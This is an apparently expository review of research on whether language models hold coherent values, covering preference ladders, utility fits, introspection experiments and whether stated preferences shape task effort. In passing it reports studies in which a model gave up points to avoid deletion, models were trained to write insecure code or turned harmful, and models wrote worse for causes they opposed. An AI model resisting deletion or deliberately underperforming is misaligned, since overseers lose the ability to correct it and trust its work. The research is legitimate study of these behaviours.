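The researchers started with 510 outcomes and removed those they couldn't make gradually better or worse in quality, such as sums of money and laws that either pass or don't. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, making a seven-step ladder with the original as step 4. People then revised 35 of the 146 ladders. *Incoherent Values?*, MINT Lab's set of slides accompanying the paper, includes this example, paraphrased here.

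| Step | What a person feels for ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 7 | Happiness beyond anything in their life so far, with laughter or tears |
| 6 | Happiness equal to the best moments of their life |
| 5 | Happiness clearly above their usual good moods |
| 4 | Happiness (the original outcome) |
| 3 | Mild happiness, only just worth the name |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness, below their usual good moods |
| 1 | A flicker of contentment too faint to call happiness |

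GPT-5.5 then checked each ladder in three ways. First, it picked the better step from every pair, shown in both orders, and its picks had to match the intended ranking at least 95% of the time. Second, it judged whether each step up changed only the intended property. Third, it sorted all seven steps after they were shuffled, and a single mistake disqualified the ladder. The numbers of ladders that passed each check were 123, 124 and 109, respectively, and 100 passed all three.

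The second check was lenient. GPT-5.5 judged all six upward steps clean in only 9 of the 146 ladders, but the researchers dropped just the 22 with strong evidence against them. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that may change something besides the intended property.

In the happiness ladder, the original outcome, step 4, has by far the plainest wording, because Claude described the other steps in more detail. If other ladders are similar, a model that favours vivid descriptions could choose step 4 less often than step 3. MINT Lab gives one real curve, in which the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between steps of this ladder and saving one alligator from death. The curve falls from step 3 to 4 and again from step 6 to 7. One curve proves little, but rescoring all the ladders without step 4 would show whether the wording matters.

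### Knowing the steps and using them

The researchers compared each step with 30 fixed outcomes from elsewhere in the original set. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic. For each ladder and fixed outcome, they plotted the share of answers that favoured the ladder option at each of the seven steps. The 100 ladders gave 3,000 of these curves for each of 16 model configurations, which included some models both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate thoughts before answering).

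The main measure is strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next. It averaged 59.5%. When the models compared steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better step 97.3% of the time.

The direct comparisons work as catch items. A score of 97.3% correct on them implies a lapse rate of only 5.4% under the earlier formula. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the falling curves reflect incoherent preferences, because the models contradict their own ranking of the steps.

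But requiring strict monotonicity turns a small error rate into a much larger failure rate. If the ten repeats in each order give the same answer, a curve depends on 14 answers, two per step. Suppose a model firmly prefers the ladder option at every step but gives the wrong answer 2.7% of the time, as in the direct comparisons. One wrong answer makes the curve fall unless it comes at step 1, so the model passes when all 12 answers after step 1 are right. This happens in about 0.973¹² = 72% of curves. Random errors could therefore account for up to 28 of the 40 percentage points by which models fall short on average.

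The same calculation for the GPT-5.4 family, in which Nano is the smallest model and Standard the largest, gives a different picture.

| Model | Direct comparisons correct | Expected pass rate if slips were the only problem | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 95.8% | 60% | 25.3% |
| Mini | 98.4% | 82% | 54.1% |
| Standard | 99.0% | 89% | 41.3% |
| Nano with reasoning | 98.5% | 83% | 58.2% |
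| Mini with reasoning | 99.2% | 91% | 74.3% |
| Standard with reasoning | 99.4% | 93% | 58.6% |

Every model scored lower than its slips predict, and Standard without reasoning scored much lower. Something other than misunderstanding the steps must be lowering these scores.

The result could still reflect a weakness of the test. When a model is shown two steps side by side, the difference is clear. In the main test, it is shown one step at a time, alongside an unrelated option such as an alligator or a tax reform, and has to rate "mild happiness" without being shown the stronger version. Error rates in the direct comparisons also don't reliably predict pass rates. Ministral-3B got 90.8% of those comparisons right, which predicts a pass rate of about 31%, but its actual pass rate was 58.2%.

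### Which curves pass

Strict monotonicity has another weakness, because a curve can pass without rising. The table shows three invented respondents.

| Respondent | Share of answers for the ladder option, steps 1 to 7 | Strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Passes |
| Always picks the ladder option | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Passes |
| Follows the steps, with one small dip | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | Fails |

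The first two respondents may not have read the steps at all. The third clearly has, and fails because of one answer in 20.

An earlier study with graded options, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), scored flat curves the opposite way. Models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a flat curve as a failure to make trade-offs, and found no trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid deletion as soon as the severity rose above 0, but showed no trade-off in the other five categories. Its completely flat curves would all have passed under strict monotonicity.

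Neither rule is right for every flat curve. A model that cares much more about points than about oversight should always pick 3. If the fixed outcome is trivial, a sensible respondent picks the ladder option at every step. Even a plateau at 0.5 can be legitimate if the options are about equally good. Buchanan and Foster found that position bias in choices between investments appeared mainly when the investments were almost identical.

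Ajayi and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and added the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether answers tend to rise from step to step and tolerates small dips. On average, 77.2% of curves rose significantly. But the test treats the 20 answers at each step as independent, and at temperature 0 they mostly aren't. If a curve stays at 0.5 for six steps and then reaches 1, the rise is significant with 20 independent answers per step (p ≈ 0.005). If the model gave only two independent answers per step and the rest were repeats, the whole rise comes from one changed answer and is far from significant.

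The two measures can give very different results. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly. So at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant rise.

These curves are probably flat because many of the comparisons are lopsided for Opus, so it chooses the same way at every step, and not because it habitually answers "A". The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from the step and the fixed outcome, and scored its predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the step labels, the score for Opus was still 0.76, so the fixed outcome alone helps a lot in predicting Opus's choices. It wouldn't help if Opus always answered "A".

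### Does the pass rate grow with size?

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the pass rate rises from Nano to Mini and then falls at Standard, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge with scale. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, might make the small model more coherent.

The share of curves that both pass and rise significantly would show how much flat curves affect this comparison. The paper's totals don't give this share, but they limit its range. If 54.1% of Mini's curves pass and 82.3% rise significantly, then between 36.4% (54.1 + 82.3 − 100) and 54.1% do both.

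| Model | Passes and rises, without reasoning | Passes and rises, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 11.4–25.3% | 35.0–58.2% |
| Mini | 36.4–54.1% | 44.3–70.0% |
| Standard | 18.5–41.3% | 24.9–58.6% |

Without reasoning, Mini scores higher than Nano on this stricter count, no matter how many curves have both properties. The fall from Mini to Standard is less certain, because their ranges overlap in both columns. The researchers could check whether the fall is real by counting the curves with both properties in their existing data.

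Even if the fall is real, it was seen in only three models from one developer. Comparing models across developers also gives little support for a size trend. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning, though these models differ in much more than size.

The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, whereas the hybrid version scored 79.5% without reasoning. MINT Lab takes this as strong support for the idea that a base model is a mixture of many characters, among which later training selects. Yet 87.4% of the base model's curves rose significantly, more than for all but one other configuration. (The paper's appendix describes the trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which contradicts this result, as the test counts only rising trends.)

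The scoring method offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The researchers read the base model's answers from its probabilities, whereas the other models produced letters. The base model can fail because a probability drops from 0.62 to 0.61 between steps. Deterministic letters would give the same score at both steps, and ties pass. The base model also has no score on the direct comparisons, which include the catch items that would show how well it understands the steps. Scoring the hybrid version by its probabilities too would make the comparison fair.

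### Why the 2025 result can still be right

A low pass rate is compatible with the good fit in *Utility Engineering* because the two studies use different standards. The 2025 study measured how many separate choices a single scale predicts, which was 92% for GPT-4o. Strict monotonicity requires six consecutive steps to be in order. If each step independently had a 92% chance of being in order, only 0.92⁶ = 61% of curves would pass. That is close to the average in the ladder study, although the two percentages measure different things.

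A utility fit also smooths out dips, because it combines many comparisons into one number per option. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from one country. The fitted utilities rose with the number saved almost without exception (an average rank correlation of 0.9998). Numbers are easier to order than degrees of happiness, and the ladder study had excluded outcomes that differ only in quantity. But even with numbers, the preference curve against a particular fixed outcome could dip while the fitted utilities kept rising.

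The ladder study therefore shows that a model's choices can fit a utility function well and still contain many local contradictions. It doesn't show that the fit fails to improve with capability, because it didn't run the 2025 tests on its models. The replication by Wang and colleagues is a closer test. When models chose between questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Without the six models that most favoured one position, it was −0.60, but the rank correlation of −0.43 was no longer significant. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 across 13 models. The researchers prefer the full set, since a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but a model doesn't have more structured values just because position affects its choices less.

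Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent respondent to score near 100%, but they tested no people. Since even some undergraduates contradicted themselves in *GARP for Kids*, people might well score lower than that on the ladders.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard. At least part of Nano's gain must come from curves that both pass and rise, because the two ranges in the table above don't overlap. The gains for Mini and Standard could come entirely from flatter curves, and fewer of their curves rose significantly with reasoning than without it.

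The effect is much smaller outside this family. Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points and Nemotron-3-Super 2.1, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 8.8. The settings also differed, since the GPT-5.4 models could produce at most 150 or 200 tokens when reasoning and the others 3,000. If the limit cut off some answers, the researchers' procedure would have excluded them, and the remaining answers would come disproportionately from questions that needed little thought.

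Where reasoning helps, it might improve how a model reports an existing preference or help it form one. The direct comparisons give a rough estimate of the first effect. Nano made fewer mistakes on them with reasoning, which by the earlier calculation should raise its pass rate by about 24 points, most of its actual gain. For Standard, the same calculation predicts about 4 of the 17 points it gained. Better reporting may explain much of the improvement in the smallest model but little of it in the largest, unless reasoning prevents more mistakes on the harder questions.

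Ajayi and colleagues also favour the view that reasoning reveals existing structure, because reasoning helped most on topics where the models were already fairly coherent. GPT-5.4 Standard improved from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, the religion category contains only one ladder, and across the three GPT-5.4 models, the least coherent model gained most.

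Studies of models' internal signals differ on when a choice forms. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function. The probes predicted this very well before the models had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the internal signal, the decision flipped in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a different setting, in which a model could also decline to act. There, probes did no better than a text-only baseline for at least the first three quarters of the reasoning, but were almost perfect by the end. Neither study involved values, and whether a suitable tool exists is often obvious from the question.

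Reasoning seems to change a model's explanation for a moral verdict more often than the verdict itself, which usually stays the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five frontier models on 100 scenarios, with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Depending on the model, the verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, and the ethical theory it cited changed in 9% to 19%. But even a few changed verdicts could matter a great deal for a ladder. If reasoning changes 6% of answers independently, 58% of curves will contain at least one change.

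Probes could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could use a probe to predict a model's choice at each step from its activations before it starts to reason, then draw the curves from those predictions. If these curves rise as steadily as the ones drawn from the final answers, reasoning mainly improves the model's report of its preference. If they are much more erratic, reasoning probably helps form the preference, although a poor probe would also produce erratic curves.

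### Dollar valuations and choices between offers

Prices allow a stricter test because they measure how strong each preference is. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a customer's priorities and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one type of question, the models estimated the most the customer would pay for an item. In the other, they were given two offers with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

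The two types of answer should agree. Suppose a model's answers put the most the customer would pay at $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $370, X is worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $80 more, so Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X. If the model instead answers that Y could cost $30 more and still match X, that answer contradicts its valuations, because it implies that Y is the better deal.

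The researchers made 48 such comparisons per model, averaging 15 answers to each question. In another 96 tests, they checked whether a direct comparison of two offers equalled the sum of two smaller steps through an offer in between.

| Model | Valuations and offer comparisons differ significantly | They clearly favour opposite offers | Direct comparison differs from the sum of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
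| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

The contradictions were mostly about amounts and seldom about which offer was better. This resembles the ladder result, where models generally moved in the right direction but often got the exact order wrong. But the models here were estimating a customer's preferences, so the answers provide little evidence about the models' own values.

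Qwen looks the most consistent in the table because its answers are noisier, and with more noise a difference has to be larger to count as significant. The researchers found the set of item values that best fitted each model's answers and measured the remaining error. For apartments, this error was $65 for Qwen and $38 for Opus, yet it was statistically significant in all three of Opus's tests and in none of Qwen's.

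Noise therefore makes a model look more consistent in this table but less coherent in *Utility Engineering*, so the two tests together could form a reversal test, like the two lists of gambles. If larger models in one family had both fewer cycles and fewer significant contradictions between their valuations and their comparisons, a drop in noise alone could not explain both improvements.

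## Models given known preferences and then asked about them

The controls described so far use a model's answers to infer a preference that nobody can observe. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a preference into a model. They then know the right answer and can test separately whether the model acts on the preference and whether it can report it.

### Random weights for fictional characters

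In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini known preferences and then asked the models about them. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute, separately for each character. They then trained the models on 50 example choices per character without stating the weights.

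As a simplified example with two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 100 for ceiling height. Each attribute runs from 0 (the lowest value on offer) to 1 (the highest).

| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.4 | −60 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = −14 |
| Condo B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −60 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.2 = 2 |

The training example shows only that Macbeth chooses condo B. After training, the model chooses between new condos, and the researchers estimate its weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they ask it to state the weights. A model that answers −50 and 90 reports its preference well. A model that answers 70 and 60 may still choose exactly as Macbeth would, but its answer describes a typical buyer, who likes space.

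The weights are random, so a model can't infer them from common sense. It also can't infer them from its own choices, because those aren't in its context when it reports the weights. The table shows the main correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices, compared with intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights, compared with weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
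| The same, with reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. In people, the highest correlation between stated and actual weights that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the models relied on their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

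Some of this improvement may come from using the scale as intended. The researchers ask how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. A model that strongly dislikes noise could reasonably answer 80, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the researchers expect −80. Learning the convention would raise the correlation by making the model better at reporting its preferences, without giving it better access to them.

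### Did the preference stay fixed?

The models' reports seem to have improved, but Plunkett and colleagues only assumed that the preferences stayed the same. They compared the new reports with weights estimated from choices the models made before they were trained to report, and they describe no test of choices after that training. The training changed the models' parameters, so it could have changed their choices too.

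In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of their own behaviour, such as how often they made biased decisions, and then measured the behaviour and the models' predictions of it again. On the bias test, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But a forecast based only on how other models behave also improved, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more typical. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore have come from the change in Llama's behaviour.

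In *Self-Interpretability*, repeating the choices after the models were trained to report would show how closely their reports match their choices. The true agreement could be higher or lower than 0.74, because the researchers trained the models to report the intended weights, and the choices may also have moved towards those weights.

### Tendencies that the training never named

Plunkett and colleagues built on *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models towards broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk, using examples that showed the behaviour without describing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. Training in both directions is a useful control, because a model that gave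 that answer regardless of its training would be wrong half the time.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of these experiments with very small changes to the models. They adjusted a single layer and counted how often a model's self-description matched its training.

| Trained tendency | Model | Matching self-descriptions |
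|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85% |
| Getting a user to say a secret word | Gemma 2 27B | 56% or 66%, depending on the word |

Each task used a different model, so the table can't show an effect of size. It does show that a model with 9 billion parameters can report a preference if the report is easy enough. For one question, the model only had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety.

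An easy question also makes the result easier to explain away. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to a model's internal activations. Such a vector might merely make the idea of risk more prominent in whatever the model writes, including its answers about itself. Asking the model about a stranger's attitude to risk would help test this. The vectors were at least specific, since one from the insecure-code model produced matching self-descriptions about risk only about 10% of the time.

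A model's self-description can also change back when a trained tendency is reversed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it behave harmfully, then on data that reversed the change. The model rated itself as more harmful after the first round of training than it did before that round or after the second. This rules out the possibility that the model describes itself the same way whatever its training, though a model that has become generally hostile might call itself harmful as part of that hostility.

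### The same preferences in models of different sizes

The experiment most relevant to scale would train the same preferences into small and large models of one family, then measure choices and reports at each size. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) came close in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They used only choices to train the preferences of the same 100 characters into five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

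All five models learned to choose by the intended weights, with a correlation of about 0.9 between those weights and the ones they used. Before the training, every model above 0.6 billion parameters reported its weights better than chance, and larger models were more accurate, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Reports became less accurate once random weights replaced common sense, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain its earlier accuracy. Someone relying on the reports alone would have concluded that the smaller models had not acquired the preferences.

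A longer look at the largest model, with better training settings, shows the two abilities separating over time.

| Training steps | Choices match intended weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Here the researchers measured the choices again, which provides evidence that *Self-Interpretability* lacks. If the model had reported the intended weights perfectly at both points, the second column of correlations would have risen by only 0.10, from 0.82 to 0.92, because the choices improved slightly. The actual rise was 0.58, so nearly all of it came from the reports.

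The comparison of sizes is less secure. The researchers chose the largest model's settings partly by how well it reported, but did not run a similar search for the smaller Qwen models. Since accurate reports appeared late in training, the smaller models might also need more training. Results from a second model family give some support for an effect of size. In 15 training runs with two Gemma 4 models, only runs with the larger, 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with good reports.

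### What the small models lacked

Poor handling of the answer format doesn't fully explain the small models' failure. The researchers discarded reports that weren't valid lists of five numbers. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, whereas confusion alone should give a correlation near zero. The negative correlation means the reports contained information about the preferences but tended to have the wrong sign.

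After the usual training, the 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately. It reported them markedly better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only later layers did not help. The model therefore had the means to report these preferences, but could use them only when training stored the preferences early enough in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for putting a preference into words works only if the preference is stored there.

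Catch items would miss this problem, because the same model can report well or badly depending on where training stored the preference.

When the largest model could reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model may be able to work out a preference it cannot state directly.

The size result doesn't apply directly to the rising coherence in *Utility Engineering*, which mostly measured choices rather than numerical reports. The five Qwen models performed about equally on choices. Evidently, a model with 0.6 billion parameters can learn 100 sets of orderly preferences and express them with the letters A and B. Small size alone therefore doesn't prevent coherent choices, at least after training that teaches the preferences and the format together.

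The correlation score also does not detect lapses, in which a model answers at random. Suppose a model with weights of −60 and 100 tosses a coin on half of the questions. Its probabilities all move towards 50%, and the estimated weights shrink to, say, −24 and 40. The researchers then rescale the weights so that the largest is 100, which restores −60 and 100. Even without rescaling, the shrinkage would not change the correlation. Models with the same score of 0.9 could therefore differ greatly in average confidence, one of the measures that rose with capability in the 2025 study.

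A modified experiment could address that study more directly by training the same preferences into models of every size through written recommendations, confirming in that format that the models had learned them equally well, and then giving the A/B test. If confidence rose and preference cycles fell with size, the trend would come from the test, because the preferences would be equal by design. The slope of that trend would indicate how much of the original curve can be explained without growth in values. Researchers could also train in some mild preferences, so that a model that always answers firmly would be scored as wrong on those.

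### Training a model to agree with a citizens' assembly

Training a model on choices might change its preferences or only its answers. Mazeika and colleagues tried to rewrite the values of Llama-3.1-8B by training it to match a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes, A or B. The researchers then adjusted the smaller model so that its probabilities for A and B matched the votes.

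Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training. But these questions had the same A/B format as the training questions, and most of their outcomes must have appeared in training. The 10,196 training questions covered 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared about 55 times on average. Some of the rise could also reflect fewer lapses, since training also gave practice with the format.

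The better test is whether the model's open-ended answers changed too. The option it named in its own words had the highest utility in the A/B test 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues say the model mostly still used its utilities, which implies that its open-ended choices had followed the new utilities.

The same numbers would fit a model whose open-ended answers never changed. Suppose the training gave a fifth of the questions a new top option. About four fifths of the original matches would remain, which is 0.8 × 36.6% = 29.3%, and a few accidental matches would bring the total to 30%. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by looking only at questions where the top option changed. If the model's open-ended answers now named the new option, its preferences had changed in a sense that goes beyond the letters it chose.

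The same doubt applies to the fictional characters, even though their preferences are known. A small Qwen model that chooses like Macbeth but can't describe his tastes might have a preference it can't report, or only a habit of answering one type of question. To count as a value under the working definition, the preference would have to appear in another format, for example when the model writes Macbeth a recommendation. The evidence for a value is stronger in the largest model, because its numerical reports agree with its choices.

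Agreement could still arise if training taught the model two separate things, a way of choosing and a stored description of the character. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call *Self-Interpretability* the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but note that it leaves this possibility open. Atkinson and colleagues tested it in 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, by estimating which of the newly trained parameters mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reporters therefore tend to use some of the same parameters for reporting as for choosing, but the two groups' scores are too mixed to tell from a single model's score whether it reports accurately.

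### Trained-in and ordinary preferences

A preference for high ceilings that a researcher trains into a model with example choices differs from one that emerges by itself because it is a simple weighted sum, applies to one kind of decision and belongs to a character the model is playing. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid tedious tasks, a preference that no training objective obviously explains.

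The gain on Jean Valjean's cereals is some evidence that the two kinds are alike, since practice in reporting trained-in weights carried over to ordinary ones. Results in *The Quine Test* (2026) suggest otherwise. Models wrote descriptions of themselves, and researchers checked whether a second model given the description would make the same choices on 110 questions. Descriptions of ordinary preferences did not bring the second model's choices closer to the first's. But when the researchers had installed the preferences through an explicit policy, the description reproduced them almost as well as the policy itself did. However, an explicit policy is already in words, unlike random weights learned from examples.

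Blandfort and Pawar found that models know little about their ordinary tendencies. Across nine tests of behaviour, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their answers about how AI agents in general would behave matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). On the four tests suitable for comparing sizes, the self-descriptions of the most capable models were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller ones. The difference was 0.02, but the margin of error was wide enough that a modest improvement remains possible.

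The contrast with the Qwen models may come from the different questions in each study. Macbeth's taste in condos affects every choice he makes between them, so a single question can reveal it. How often a model gives in under pressure depends on its behavior across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this rate may not be represented in any one of them. General values, such as how much a model cares about human lives, could resemble either. If they are more like the rate of giving in, results about a trained taste for high ceilings will make them look easier to report than they are.

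## Whether stated preferences guide what models do

Even if a model describes its general preferences poorly, they could still influence what it does. To count as values under the working definition, they must show in its actions as well as its answers. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a model that picks A over B in a test has made a choice, but one with no consequences. Researchers have therefore looked for preferences in more realistic behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compared models' stated preferences with their choices in more detailed scenarios. A stricter test is to give a model a task and make an outcome it prefers depend on how well it performs.

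### Writing for a preferred cause

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran this test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven models made forced choices between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of various religions, saving animals, saving people from various countries, and political policies. The choices were coherent, in that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

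The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie. The researchers used the same procedure for three other comparisons.

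| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins, without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort | Same prompt without this instruction | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

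Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the effort instruction did in 25. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes were ties. Leaving out ties exaggerates any real advantage, so the 51.2% figure, if anything, overstates the evidence that preferences motivate models.

If stated preferences guided what models do, a wider gap in utility should bring a larger advantage. The slope of the win rate against the gap was 0.0040, with a 95% interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. When the researchers compared prompts that mentioned an outcome with one that mentioned none, the slope against the outcome's own utility was 0.0047 (−0.0060 to 0.0154). Neither slope differs reliably from zero, but these trends are weaker evidence than the average. In a separate estimate, the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage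 points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, so the upper limit would still allow the win rate to differ by about 12 points between the narrowest gap and the widest.

The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%. The researchers attribute this to the policies, where models seemed to write worse for low-ranked policies but no better for high-ranked ones. The lowest-ranked policies include proposals such as a national abortion ban, which the models apparently oppose, whereas the lowest-ranked outcome in the religion rankings is one person saved, which is still a good outcome. Most of the comparisons were therefore between a large benefit and a small one.

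Together with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that models hold back for causes they oppose but do not try harder for causes they favour. The true effect of harmful outcomes may be larger than measured, since the researchers removed refusals before the analysis. But they had picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal.

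The researchers found no relation between a model's size and whether its stated preferences guided what it did. Qwen3.5 9B was nearly as coherent as Qwen3.6 Plus (93.6% and 95.6% of held-out choices), and neither wrote better for outcomes it preferred. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

### Objections to the null result

Readers of an online summary of the experiment asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. The researchers replied that the effort instruction easily beat the baseline, which rules out a simple ceiling, while high-ranked outcomes did not beat it (48.6% of wins, with an interval from 45.7% to 51.4%). They had chosen writing tasks to avoid a ceiling, after finding that a similar instruction did not raise scores on mathematics, science and coding tests.

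The effort instruction also made the texts longer, by 66 words on average for incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The instruction may have worked partly as a request for a fuller answer. If so, the result shows that models can write differently when asked, but not that they have spare effort to use for their own purposes.

The models might also have recognised that the sponsor was fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes changed the models' writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning and more often took the scenario at face value. The reasoning is the better evidence, because a model could react to the word "bioweapons" without believing that anyone would fund them.

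One reader suggested that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, rewards quality so heavily that a model's preferences no longer affect the quality of its output. The researchers agreed that base models would be interesting to test, but saw no reason to expect them to act on their preferences more than assistants do. This objection is harder to dismiss than the others, because an assistant trained to respond to instructions and ignore rewards would behave as these seven models did, whatever it preferred.

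Nor is there a human comparison. A professional translator might work equally carefully for a large charity and a small one.

### Trying harder and choosing differently

A null result on effort says little about choice. Suppose an agent values an outcome at U, and extra effort costs it c and raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The effort is worthwhile if 0.2 × U is greater than c. If c is 0.1, it is worthwhile both for an outcome worth 10 and for one worth 1, so the agent writes equally well for either. If c is 3, it is worthwhile for neither. The writing differs only if c lies between 0.2 and 2. Yet in a straight choice between the two outcomes, the agent always takes the one worth 10. (If U is negative, the agent has a reason to write badly, which fits the result for harmful outcomes.)

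Models' choices between tasks match what they say about those tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate sessions, the models saw 1,500 pairs of tasks and were told to choose one from each pair and do it, but the researchers stopped them once they had chosen. Each model saw each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, its rating for that task was on average about 12 points higher than its rating for the other.

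The table gives the average difference for each model. The last column is calculated from the study's regression slopes, assuming that a model that rates two tasks equally picks each half the time.

| Model | Rating of chosen task minus rating of the other | Chance of choosing a task with a rating 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2 | 78% |
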